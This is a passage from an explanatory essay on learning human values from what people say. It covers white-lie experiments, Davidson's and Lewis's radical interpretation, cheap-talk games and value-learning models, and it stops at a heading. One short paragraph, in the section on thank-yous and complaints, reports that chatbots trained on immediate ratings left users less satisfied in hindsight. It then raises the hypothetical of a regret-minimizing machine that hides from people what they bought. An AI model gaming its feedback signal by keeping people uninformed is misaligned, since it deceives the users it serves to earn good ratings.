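Armstrong answers that these mixed planners are more complicated, so a preference for simplicity can finally count against them, especially if the observer repeats the experiment in different versions. Suppose there are 20 versions, one with swords and phones, another with tea and coffee, and so on. Each time, Ruth goes after one thing and says she is glad to have it. Someone might say that she was sincere in some versions and a failed liar in the rest. There are 2²⁰ ways to divide the versions, about a million, and specifying an arbitrary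 one takes about 20 bits, while "rational throughout" takes the same few bits however many versions there are.

Repeating the trials does less to rule out the possibility that Ruth acts competently but fails every time she tries to lie. Describing her this way takes one extra clause, which stays the same length however many trials there are, so the rational reading's advantage in simplicity stays fixed. Varying the trials may help more. If Ruth has to ask for the sword to get it, her request is both a statement and an action, and the mixed planner needs another rule to cover it. Even then, simplicity seems to help partly because Armstrong began with two simple planners. In their later work, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one degenerate pair can cover some situations and another the rest, and they see no reason to think a sensible pair would be simpler than that combination.

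### Thank-yous and complaints

Armstrong himself objects that whether a remark is honest depends on its context. Ruth might be speaking in private, or she might be thanking a beloved but formal relative who has just handed her the sword.

Psychologists have run experiments much like this one. Williams (2010), in *Children's antisocial and prosocial lies to familiar and unfamiliar adults*, asked 80 children aged six to nine to rank five prizes, including a pair of socks and some flashcards. Either a parent or an experimenter later gave each child the prize they had ranked last and asked how they liked it. When a parent asked, 59 percent of the children said they liked it, compared with 80 percent when an experimenter asked. Just over half of the children who lied could also name something they liked about the prize and say what they would do with it, so asking for details would not have exposed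 them.

The listener's feelings make a large difference to what children say. Sun, Du and Cui (2026), in *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict*, asked Chinese children aged four to eleven to judge a clumsy painting, after checking that they could tell good paintings from bad. When the artist was in the room, sighing about working hard but not being any good, 75 percent of the children called the painting good, although an experimenter had asked for their true opinion. Only 17 percent called it good when the artist was absent and reportedly did not care. In a second experiment, with children aged six and over, the artist was absent but hoped to improve the painting before a competition, and only 12 percent called it good. Sincere liking could hardly explain the gap between 75 and 17 percent, though some of the children who praised the painting may have meant it.

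It is unclear whether closeness makes people lie more or less. The children in Williams's study lied less to their parents than to strangers, but Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which children told more white lies to adults they knew. In *Liking and Lying*, Bell and DePaulo (1996) found that women told more kind lies to art students whom the experimenters had led them to like, which better fits Armstrong's example of the beloved relative.

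Comparisons are more reliable than single verdicts. DePaulo and Bell (1996), in *Truth and Investment*, asked 94 students to pick their two favorite and two least favorite paintings from a set of 19 and rate them privately on a nine-point scale. The students then discussed the paintings with an art student, who described one from each pair as her own work or a favorite of hers. For disliked paintings that mattered to her, the private ratings averaged 2.3, but the students reported trying to convey a liking of about 4.0. Even students told to be honest admitted being less honest about these paintings than about other disliked ones. For liked paintings that did not matter to her, the conveyed liking averaged 6.4, so kindness narrowed the gap but did not reverse the order. The condition α ≥ 0 requires only that Ruth's remarks put the gifts in the right order. The students had strong likes and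 dislikes, though, and kindness might have hidden or reversed a weaker preference.

All of these experimenters needed a record of what people really thought, and they took it from a ranking, a sorting task or a private questionnaire. They assumed honesty in one setting to measure dishonesty in another. That assumption is reasonable, but it already includes a condition about context.

The figures also let us estimate roughly how strongly a thank-you indicates that a child likes a prize. Suppose she is equally likely to like or dislike it, and always says so if she likes it. If 80 percent of the children who dislike it also say they like it, then hearing "I like it" raises the probability that she does from 50 percent to just 56 percent. With Sun and colleagues' figure of 17 percent, the probability rises to 85 percent. Under these assumptions, a complaint would show that she dislikes the prize,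 because no child who liked it would complain. This gives some support to Armstrong's choice of regret, since "I'm unhappy with my gift" is hard to explain as good manners. But people also differ in how readily they express regret. A commenter on his post imagined someone with "hyperregret disorder," who regrets every choice, so that the regrets are no evidence of what the person values.

Researchers already rely on regret in this way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude for cases in which using it led people to act against their own values. Conversations seldom reveal people's values directly, so the researchers treated expressions of regret as a sign that someone had acted against them. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later said, "it wasn't me." Such actions appeared in 0.018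 percent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because people may regret something and never come back to say so. But it could also be lower, because someone whose message has ended a friendship has a motive to disown it, even if it said what they meant at the time.

Sincere statements can also conflict. *RLHS* (2025) describes a test of chatbot training in which people consulted a chatbot about a product, decided whether to buy it, and rated their satisfaction, then rated it again with hindsight. Among people whose chatbot had learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction fell significantly. Both ratings may have been honest, so an observer would have to decide which rating counts. Armstrong warned that trusting regret without other normative assumptions to balance it might produce a machine that minimizes regret. It could easily do that by keeping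 people from finding out what they bought.

### A list of exceptions

An observer might hope to detect insincerity directly instead of listing contexts. In *Using lying to detect human values* (2018), Armstrong suggested training a machine to recognize lies about facts and then applying it to statements about values. This relies on a further normative assumption, that the two kinds of lying look alike. He expected this because people carry a model of their own values, which makes those values feel like facts to them.

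The evidence suggests that people are poor lie detectors. In DePaulo and Bell's experiment, people who watched videotapes noticed that speakers were less honest about paintings the art student cared about, but still wrongly believed that the speakers liked those paintings slightly more than the others. A machine might do better, but it would still miss people who are wrong about themselves. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal thought that most people who claim values they obviously lack sincerely believe they have them. If hesitations and grimaces come from the intention to deceive, the machine would also reject the failed liar's remark about the sword, even though it is true.

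Without a detector, the observer needs a rule for when to believe people, and Armstrong thinks simplicity stops helping here. "Her remarks about her gifts are true" is a short rule, and over 20 trials it settled which gift Ruth preferred each time. A rule that fitted the experiments would have to account for who is listening, how they feel, what they hope to do next, how old the speaker is and what she has found out so far. If the observer says only that honesty depends on the context, any remark might be an exception. There are then about a million ways to decide which of Ruth's 20 sets of remarks to believe, and each set the observer disbelieves leaves another α open.

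Preferring the shortest list of exceptions would not solve this, because the shortest list is empty, and with no exceptions every polite thank-you would count as proof of delight. The real exceptions seem to be numerous and irregular, so a simplicity prior counts against them just as it does against exceptions invented to protect a favorite theory. Armstrong concedes that without a complicated account of when to trust regret, the observer must again try to tell complex biases apart from actual values. He still thinks it helps somewhat to assume that stated regret is *often* correct, and he suggests asking people which of their regrets are genuine, which requires trusting those answers too.

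One of his doubts about context is that when Ruth says "I'm unhappy with my gift," she may be talking about a different gift. This is possible even if she is neither being polite nor lying.

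## What assuming fixed word meanings rules out

Even if Ruth is talking about the gift in her hands, an observer who trusts her has to know what she means by "happy" and "unhappy." Suppose she learned the two words with their meanings swapped. She gets the sword, says "I'm happy with my gift," and means that she is disappointed. Her remark is true, and she meant it to be, so she satisfies both of the honesty assumptions that together picked out the Ruth most people would recognize. But she would rather have had the phone. With the usual meanings, those assumptions imply α ≥ 0, and with the swapped meanings, they imply α ≤ 0.

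People can usually clear up a mix-up like this. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, mention American visitors to Greece, where "ne" means yes and the word for no sounds a little like "okay." A visitor who asks whether a bus goes to the harbor can check the answer by riding it. But nobody can directly observe whether Ruth wanted the sword, which is what the observer hoped to learn from her remark. The observer therefore has to work out the meanings of Ruth's words as well as her reward function and her planner, and a mistake about one of them can hide a mistake about another.

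### Solving for belief, desire and meaning together

Philosophers call this problem *radical interpretation*, which means making sense of a speaker without a dictionary or prior knowledge of what the speaker thinks or wants. In an early version from 1960, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people who say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might refer to rabbits or to parts still attached to a rabbit, and pointing doesn't help because anyone who points at one also points at the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the lesson is that there is no single correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

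Donald Davidson took up the problem in 1973. If Ruth says "the coffee is ready," a stranger can't tell what she believes without knowing what the sentence means, and can't tell what it means without knowing what she believes. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, he thought an interpreter could break this circle by holding either belief or meaning fixed. He chose belief, and assumed that speakers are mostly right about what is in front of them. If Ruth accepts "the coffee is ready" when the coffee is ready and rejects it when it isn't, the sentence probably means that the coffee is ready.

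If we don't assume that word meanings are fixed, a mistake and an unusual meaning can look the same. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, considers a learner who says "that's a cow" in front of a bull. She may be wrong about the animal, or she may be correct because her word "cow" also covers bulls. Davidson thinks her use of that one sentence can't settle which, so he would look at related sentences, such as "that's an udder."

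The same question arises with Ruth, who says she values honesty but once lied about a friend's haircut. She may have fallen short of her values, or she may use "honesty" in a sense that permits white lies, in which case she did nothing she disapproves of. The first explanation attributes the mismatch between her claim and her behavior to her planner, the second to her use of the word. Misunderstandings about what a word covers are far more common than a reversed dictionary. Asking Ruth whether white lies count as dishonest will often help, but her answer will also need interpreting.

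In a 1980 essay, Davidson adds desire to the things an interpreter has to work out. The interpreter starts with evidence of which of two sentences a person would rather have true, but doesn't yet know what either sentence means. The person's preference depends on what the sentences mean to her, how much she values what they describe, and how likely she thinks various outcomes are. Davidson adapts Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to separate these three influences.

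The interpreter first looks for logical words. Take a sentence that can't be false, such as "it will rain or it won't," and score its desirability as 0. If "it will rain" would be better news than that, then "it won't rain" can't be better news as well, because the empty sentence averages over the two possibilities. Davidson shows that if a connective fits this pattern for every sentence, it has to mean "not both," and an interpreter can define "not," "and" and "or" from that. Given the word for "not," the interpreter can work out how probable Ruth thinks any sentence *s* is:

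$$\mathrm{prob}(s)=\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{des}(s)/\mathrm{des}(\text{not-}s)}.$$

If *s* scores 3 and its negation scores −1, Ruth must give *s* a probability of 1/4, since a quarter of 3 and three quarters of −1 add up to 0. Jeffrey had shown how to get the scores from a large enough set of preferences. Finally, the interpreter watches which events raise and lower these probabilities. If the probability she gives to a sentence jumps whenever the coffee is ready, that sentence is probably about coffee.

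Davidson accepts that an interpreter can still assign different meanings to Ruth's words, within limits, by making compensating changes to the beliefs they attribute to her. He finds this no more troubling than the choice between grams and ounces.

But his method also allows a more troubling change. Suppose the interpreter mistakes aversion for preference and reverses the sign of every desirability. The scores 3 and −1 become −3 and 1, and the formula still gives a probability of 1/4. The pattern that identified "not both" still holds as well. So the interpreter would credit Ruth with the same beliefs and translate nearly all her words the same way, but get all her desires backwards. The exceptions would be words such as "want." Ruth accepts "I want coffee" when coffee ranks high with her. The interpreter would think it ranked low at those times, and so would translate "want" as "dread."

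Davidson expected a faulty test of preference to yield nothing intelligible. That seems too optimistic for this fault, at least if the interpreter relies only on the formal constraints. Davidson adds a further constraint, that an interpreter can understand other people only by finding their values largely similar to the interpreter's own. This would rule out the possibility that Ruth dreads everything she seems to like, but it is an assumption about her values that the interpreter has to make before listening to her.

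### Lewis's six constraints

In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move and what sounds he would make in other circumstances. From these facts, the interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis wanted to use this thought experiment to find the constraints that connect the physical facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings, and he proposed six.

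| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in the interpreter's opinion, allowing for his different evidence and upbringing |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to share a convention of speaking truthfully in their language |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
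| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether he states them in his language or the interpreter states them in another |

Truthfulness and manifestation are the principles about how Karl uses speech. Generativity and the triangle principle also concern language, but only how the interpreter assigns and translates meanings. To illustrate truthfulness, Lewis supposes that "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present. Karl should then want to avoid saying it unless there is a lion, expect other people to want the same, and believe there is a lion when he hears someone else say it.

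Manifestation is the closest of the six to the honesty assumption, but Lewis states it only for beliefs. He thinks there should be a companion principle for desires but admits that he doesn't quite see how to state it. An observer would need that principle to learn Ruth's values from what she says. Manifestation alone would establish at most that she *believes* she is trying to cut down on coffee.

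Lewis's principles exclude the three odd readings of "I value honesty." If Ruth's words and her returning the shopkeeper's money are both reflexes, she has no reasons for them, which violates rationalization. So does the reading on which she always does the opposite of what she wants. The Ruth who just likes saying those three words has a good reason to say them, so an interpreter needs charity to exclude her. Truthfulness would also exclude her if the sentence had its usual meaning, since she doesn't value honesty, but the interpreter is choosing the meanings too. If "I value honesty" means "somebody has brought up honesty," her sentence is true every time she says it. Generativity counts against this translation, because "value" and "honesty" appear in many other sentences, and an interpreter would need special rules to keep those intelligible.

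An interpreter therefore works out Ruth's values mainly through charity and rationalization, neither of which is specifically about speech. In the procedure Lewis favored, the interpreter first uses those two principles to work out all of Karl's beliefs and desires, treating his speech like the rest of his behavior. The interpreter then uses truthfulness and generativity to assign meanings to his sentences, so Karl's desires help determine what his words mean. Lewis also considered a procedure based on Davidson's work, which starts from the sentences Karl accepts. He doubted that it was adequate, partly because it neglects what Karl's other behavior shows about his beliefs. If neither procedure worked, the interpreter could try every complete interpretation and keep those that best fit all six principles.

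Lewis refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy all the principles perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, his desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. He called this a credo and gave no proof of it. If anyone proved him wrong, he would conclude that some constraints were still missing. He did concede that when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, several may come equally close, and he gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible case. He also conceded that the meanings of whole sentences don't settle the meanings of their parts, as Quine's examples suggest.

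Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't conflict with the credo, because it applies to an observer who assumes neither charity nor rationalization. The thief may be the more important case for anyone who wants to help people. Ruth's feelings about coffee are probably somewhat confused too, and Lewis's principles might leave them unsettled even if her words have their ordinary meanings. Lewis accepted in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that if several interpretations tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict.

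The postscripts also revise the problem so that the interpreter looks for the best account of people of Karl's kind and then applies it to him. Lewis compares this to reading a faulty calculator's memory by the standard of other calculators of the same model. The revision makes it harder to claim that Ruth alone has "want" and "dread" reversed. It is less effective against the claim that *everyone* pursues what they dread and uses "want" to say so, because that claim treats people alike, and an interpreter still needs rationalization to rule it out.

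### Talk that costs nothing

Economists have a related result under much stronger assumptions. Even if speakers are rational and everyone knows what the speakers want, meanings are still undetermined. The result concerns *cheap talk*, messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin illustrate it with Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and the Rayco Corporation, which has two jobs and thinks each ability level is equally likely. The first number in each cell is Sally's payoff and the second is Rayco's.

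| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low ability | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally and Rayco want the same thing here, so she can tell the truth and Rayco can believe her. This is an equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing strategy alone. It is also an equilibrium for Sally to say "my ability is low" when it is high and "my ability is high" when it is low, provided Rayco interprets the words that way. She could equally say "swordfish" for high and "sauerkraut" for low. Streb's *Optimal Relevance in Imperfect Information Games* (2015) credits Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) with the general point that any reassignment of messages to meanings gives another equilibrium.

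Rayco might also ignore everything Sally says. It would then always offer the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. Sally would have no reason to choose her words carefully, and since her words would carry no information, Rayco would have no reason to start listening. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) state that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium of this kind.

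Farrell and Rabin call the differences between the informative equilibria inessential, because Sally ends up in the right job in all of them. An outsider could also work out what "swordfish" meant by watching enough people say it and then do well in demanding jobs, because ability eventually shows up in performance. If Sally were reporting what she valued, the outsider would need some other way of knowing her values to work out what her words meant.

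Sally's preferences also affect how much her words can convey. If she wanted the demanding job whatever her ability, she would always claim high ability, and Rayco could learn nothing from the claim. In many cases, the speaker's interests partly match the listener's. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that such a speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

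For example, suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she wants Rayco's estimate to be as close as possible to 0.1 above the truth. In an equilibrium with two messages, she says "low" if her ability is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. Rayco then estimates her ability as the midpoint of the range, either 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she would like Rayco to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so she has no reason to prefer either message. If she wanted to exaggerate by only 0.05, the dividing line would be 0.4. The meaning of "low" therefore depends on how much she wants to exaggerate. Rayco can allow for this because it knows what she wants, but an observer who is using her words to find that out cannot.

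Real conversations rarely go wrong in these ways. Farrell and Rabin think babbling would be absurd in Sally's case, since people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a remark and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. Farrell's 1993 paper builds on this by assuming a common language, so that even an unexpected message has a clear literal meaning and listeners only have to decide whether to believe it. Lai and Lim (2018) tested his theory in laboratory games. When messages had literal meanings, pairs more often played an equilibrium in which the sender revealed everything if that equilibrium passed Farrell's test. Streb and Torrens, in *Meaningful Talk*, go further by making literal meaning part of the definition of an equilibrium, which rules out equilibria where people use ordinary words in a private sense.

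These are reasonable ways to study English speakers, but they take the language as given. Blume (2021), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, considers how to model people who only partly share a language, as is probably usual when people talk about values. When Ruth says she is "cutting down," she may mean one cup fewer a day or one fewer a month. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that agents with complex aims can't reliably align their values without language. That may well be right, but it leaves open what else a listener has to know.

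### Where value-learning models get their meanings

Programs that learn people's goals from instructions need a definite rule connecting words to rewards. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide one that covers many kinds of human feedback to robots, including speech. They treat an utterance as a choice from a set of things the person might have said, and assume that people tend to choose utterances that describe good outcomes. The probability that someone says *u* is

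$$P(u\mid r,C)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(u)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

Here *r* is the person's reward function, which assigns a reward to each complete course of action ξ the robot could take. The *choice set* *C* contains everything the person might have said. The *grounding function* ψ maps each utterance to the courses of action it describes, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages their rewards. The *rationality parameter* β (unrelated to the weight β in the sword example) measures how reliably the person picks the utterance with the highest expected reward. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large, she almost always picks the best one.

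Their example is "Avoid the rug," which they ground in the set of routes that stay off the rug, with each route equally likely. Suppose a robot can take four routes across Ruth's living room, two over the rug and two around it. If she minds about the rug, a route around it is worth 1 to her and a route over it is worth 0. She can say "avoid the rug," with an expected reward of 1, or "go any way you like," with an expected reward of 0.5. With β = 2, she says "avoid the rug" 73 percent of the time. If she doesn't mind, she is equally likely to say either. If the robot starts with even odds that she minds, hearing "avoid the rug" raises its confidence that she does to 59 percent.

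The choice set can matter as much as the words. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Suppose Ruth wants the robot either to move about on land or to stay still. The behavior she wants is worth 1 to her, and anything else is worth 0. "Do not go into the water" allows both behaviors, so its expected reward is 0.5 whichever she wants. If her only alternative was "go into the water," the robot learns nothing from the instruction about which she wants. But if her alternative was "stay still," and β is 2, the same instruction makes it 73 percent likely that she wants the robot to move. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues show that their formula is equivalent to a standard model of it, the *rational speech acts* model.

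The formula makes it possible to calculate how much an utterance reveals if the observer takes nothing else for granted. Suppose Ruth can say "A" or "B," and each word describes one of two options. If option A is worth 1 to her, option B is worth 0 and β is 2, she says "A" with probability

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}}\approx 0.88.$$

If the rewards are reversed and β is −2, she tends to pick the worse option, and the probability is $e^{0}/(e^{0}+e^{-2})$, which is again 0.88. The probability is also 0.88 if the rewards are reversed, β stays at 2, and "A" describes option B, because she is then naming the option she prefers.

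| Option she prefers | β | What "A" describes | Probability that she says "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Option A | 0.88 |
| B | −2 | Option A | 0.88 |
| B | 2 | Option B | 0.88 |
| A | −2 | Option B | 0.88 |

The last row reverses β and the word meanings but keeps the rewards the same. She prefers A in two rows and B in the other two, so an observer who started out considering all four equally likely would learn nothing about her preference, however often she spoke. The observer also couldn't tell how strong her preference was, because doubling β and halving the rewards still gives 0.88.

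Watching Ruth take option A for herself 88 percent of the time would help show what her words mean. If the same β applies to both her choices and her statements, this observation rules out the two rows in which "A" describes option B. That leaves the sensible account and its mirror image, which still differ on what she wants.

Researchers avoid this standoff by fixing everything except the rewards. Jeon and colleagues justify their formula by considering a person whose choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, with a smaller margin giving a higher β. This excludes a person who systematically picks the worst option, so the positive sign of β comes from an assumption about people. The grounding function, which determines which courses of action fit an instruction, also has to come from somewhere else, and Jeon and colleagues describe learning it as a key difficulty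 in using language. A program could learn it from examples that people have labeled, but it would then rely on the labelers to understand the instructions and report their understanding sincerely.

The designer also has to guess the choice set, since nobody observes what Ruth considered saying but didn't. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred rewards worse. They add that a robot with a bad enough model of the person may learn a reward function worse than one a designer wrote by hand.

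All these assumptions are fairly safe for a robot crossing a living room. The designer can see where the rug is and which routes avoid it, and most people who give the robot directions want it to follow them. "I value honesty" is harder to ground, because a designer would have to decide which of Ruth's possible lives count as honest, including whether an honest life allows her to praise a friend's bad haircut.

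### When the speaker has other aims

In Jeon and colleagues' formula, Ruth chooses her words only for what they describe. People often speak for other reasons, as the children who praised a clumsy painting in front of the artist presumably did. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, by Yoon, Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2020), extends the rational speech acts model to a speaker who weighs three aims: giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and coming across well. A listener who models the speaker this way has to infer her opinion and her aims together. If a friend says that your poem "wasn't terrible," you may conclude that she didn't think much of it and was trying to spare your feelings.

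A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one remark can be evidence about both the speaker's opinion and her aim in speaking. A baker asks Ruth about a cake, and she says either "lovely" or "not for me." If she wants to be informative, she says "lovely" 88 percent of the time when she liked the cake and 12 percent of the time when she didn't. If she wants to be kind, she says it 88 percent of the time either way. Before she answers, the baker thinks she is equally likely to have liked the cake or not, and equally likely to be kind or informative. Hearing "lovely" raises the probability that she liked the cake and the probability that she is being kind to 64 percent each. Hearing "not for me" raises the probability that she disliked it and the probability that she is being informative to 81 percent each.

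These results depend heavily on what the baker expected of Ruth. If he was 90 percent sure that she would be kind, her saying "lovely" makes it only 52 percent likely that she liked the cake. If he was 90 percent sure that she would be informative, the figure is 82 percent.

They also depend on which aims he considers. Suppose he allows for a third possibility, as likely as the other two, that Ruth is spiteful and says "not for me" 88 percent of the time whatever she thinks. Then if she says "not for me," the probability that she disliked the cake is only 63 percent. To infer Ruth's aim from her remark, the baker has to know which aims she might have, how each would affect what she says, and what the phrases literally mean. Yoon and colleagues established the literal meanings separately by asking other people.

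If the baker still can't decide whether "lovely" was a compliment or a kindness, he could ask Ruth whether she was just being polite.

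## Asking people which of their statements to trust

Ruth assures the baker that she wasn't just being polite, but she might say that out of politeness too. He has asked a *second-order question*, one about an earlier answer, and how much he learns from her reply depends on how she tends to answer such questions. Suppose he was 70 percent sure beforehand that she had liked the cake. If she describes her own remarks correctly nine times out of ten, her assurance should raise that to 95 percent. If she always says she meant it, he should stay at 70 percent. If she is wrong nine times out of ten, he should drop to 21 percent.

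A questioner could ask someone whether her assurance was sincere, but to trust her answer he would need to know how reliable her assurances are. Someone who always tells the truth and someone who always lies would both answer yes to "Was that true?", no matter how many times he asked.

### Labels for lies and biases

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong raises this regress against a natural proposal for machine learning. Researchers would collect many statements about values, have people label the lies and half-truths, and train a program to discount similar statements. Armstrong objects that the labels are human statements too, so "I am telling the truth in the previous statement" can mislead just as "I am not racist" can.

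Using different people as labelers doesn't end the regress, because their own biases affect which of the speakers' statements they label as biased. A labeler who can't imagine anyone preferring tea will mark "I'd rather have tea" as politeness rather than a real preference. Several labelers may agree about this and all be wrong, and the program would learn their shared prejudice as readily as it would learn a correct judgment.

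The labels would still be very useful to an observer who simply assumed they were true. If Ruth says which of her 20 sets of remarks about her gifts she meant, her answers pick out one of the million or so ways to decide which to believe. The observer no longer needs a theory about formal relatives and hurt feelings, since the rule "believe the remarks she says she meant" is short and stays the same length however many remarks there are. But "believe only the remarks she says she didn't mean" is just as short, so the observer needs a reason other than simplicity to prefer the first rule.

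Asking Ruth "was that choice a mistake?" would similarly help identify her planner. Suppose she drank coffee on 30 mornings and says that 12 of those coffees were mistakes. An observer who trusts her infers that she preferred coffee on 18 mornings and drank it out of habit, against her preference, on the other 12. Without that trust, the observer has only 30 coffees and 30 remarks, which are still compatible with every reward function.

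Armstrong asks whether anyone would be comfortable treating the output of such a program as the definition of human values. He thinks it would be "not completely useless" but would probably fail horribly in unusual cases. He prefers to start with the emotions and the stories about themselves that people consider important. Researchers would train a program to recognize these, imperfectly but better than chance, before applying it to what people say. The program could then also ask its own questions. Nobody would label individual statements as true or false.

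The stories matter because they contain a view of what counts as a value. People tend to explain themselves by a few rich emotions, such as shame or joy, and to dismiss small isolated preferences as quirks or compulsions. A program that had learned this habit would presumably classify a taste for saying the words "I value honesty", whatever they mean, as a quirk. Armstrong admits that recognizing emotions also depends on human labels, and says that all training data are human answers of some sort. He suspects that some ways of using those answers work better than others. That seems plausible, but he reports no test of it.

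### Savage changes his mind

Since the 1950s, decision theorists have been asking people whether their choices were mistakes. One of the first to answer was the statistician Leonard Savage, himself a decision theorist. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave him two hypothetical choices between gambles, which Savage later laid out as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
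|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred A to B, and D to C. Many people do, but it broke a principle of his own theory. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by Savage's *sure-thing principle* they should make no difference to either choice. Without them, the two choices are identical. In terms of expected utility, with $u(0)=0$ and prizes in millions, preferring A to B requires

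$$0.11\,u(0.5) > 0.10\,u(2.5),$$

and preferring D to C requires the opposite. No assignment of values to the prizes gives both.

After thinking it over, Savage switched from D to C. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he wrote "I have corrected an error." If we trust his later verdict, he never really wanted D. But he had a theory to protect, and someone who trusted first reactions more could say that he wanted D and talked himself out of it. Both accounts explain his later verdict, which is itself part of the behavior they have to explain.

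Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried the same thing in 1974 with people who had no stake in the theory. Their subjects made choices like Savage's, read arguments for and against those choices, and chose again. Few changed their minds, and violations of the principle remained common. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the study had only 29 subjects and no real money at stake, but they add that more recent experiments with proper payments support the result.

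If the second choice is the one to trust, most of these people were not making a mistake by their own standards. Avoiding the regret of taking B, drawing ticket 1 and missing out on a guaranteed half million dollars might have been worth a good deal to them. But a person may also repeat a choice because the argument against it was hard to follow, or because changing it would be embarrassing.

### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

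Slovic and Tversky showed people arguments about particular gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which general rules they wanted to follow, so that the advice they later received would be their own. The 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six standard rules of rational choice, shown as patterns of colored circles. One was *transitivity*, which says that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. Another was *stochastic dominance*, which says that you should take a lottery if, for every prize level, it gives you a better chance of winning at least that much.

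For each rule, subjects could have a choice made for them according to the rule or make it themselves, and either decision could determine their pay. They then chose among real lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their lottery choices. They could change those choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

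About 85 percent of subjects adopted any given rule, but adopting a rule did not make them more likely to follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever was on the screen, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about one subject in ten adopted any given opposite rule. The table gives the share of conflicts that ended in each way.

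| What the subject did | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the lotteries to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Did both, or made a change that didn't resolve it | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck's "key assumption" is that when people revise their decisions to make them consistent, the original decision was a mistake. On that assumption, nearly half of the conflicts with standard rules came from mistaken lottery choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that people know more at the last stage, when they can see the rule and their choices side by side. This is a good reason to take the revisions seriously, but the assumption is still normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since the same revisions would fit a person who chose well the first time and then gave in to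 the rule.

Some revisions are hard to accept as corrections. Sixteen of the conflicts involved the opposite of stochastic dominance, the rule of choosing the lottery with the *worse* chances. In about seven of them, the subject gave up the better lottery to follow this rule. If every revision corrects a mistake, these people were wrong to choose the better lottery in the first place. Most readers will suspect that the subjects were confused or felt an urge to follow rules, but those readers are then deciding which revisions count by using their own view of what people want.

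The 37 percent who left their conflicts unresolved pose a different problem, because they stood by both a rule and a choice that broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck accept that it isn't obvious which to call the mistake. They suspect that many subjects were tired. In a version where it cost a dollar to choose without a rule, people left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65 percent at their last. If fatigue is the explanation, what counts as a person's considered view depends on how long the session has been running.

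A follow-up with 500 people online tested a rule called *independence*, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shouldn't reverse a preference between them. When people adopted the rule and then broke it, they changed their lottery choices to fit it in 31 percent of cases, the same rate as for the opposite rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave everyone a test of whether they stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. Below-average scorers were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop the rule (36 against 17 percent), while above-average scorers did the two about equally often. An observer who trusted only the more reflective people would therefore find less support for the rule.

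### Two tests from 2026

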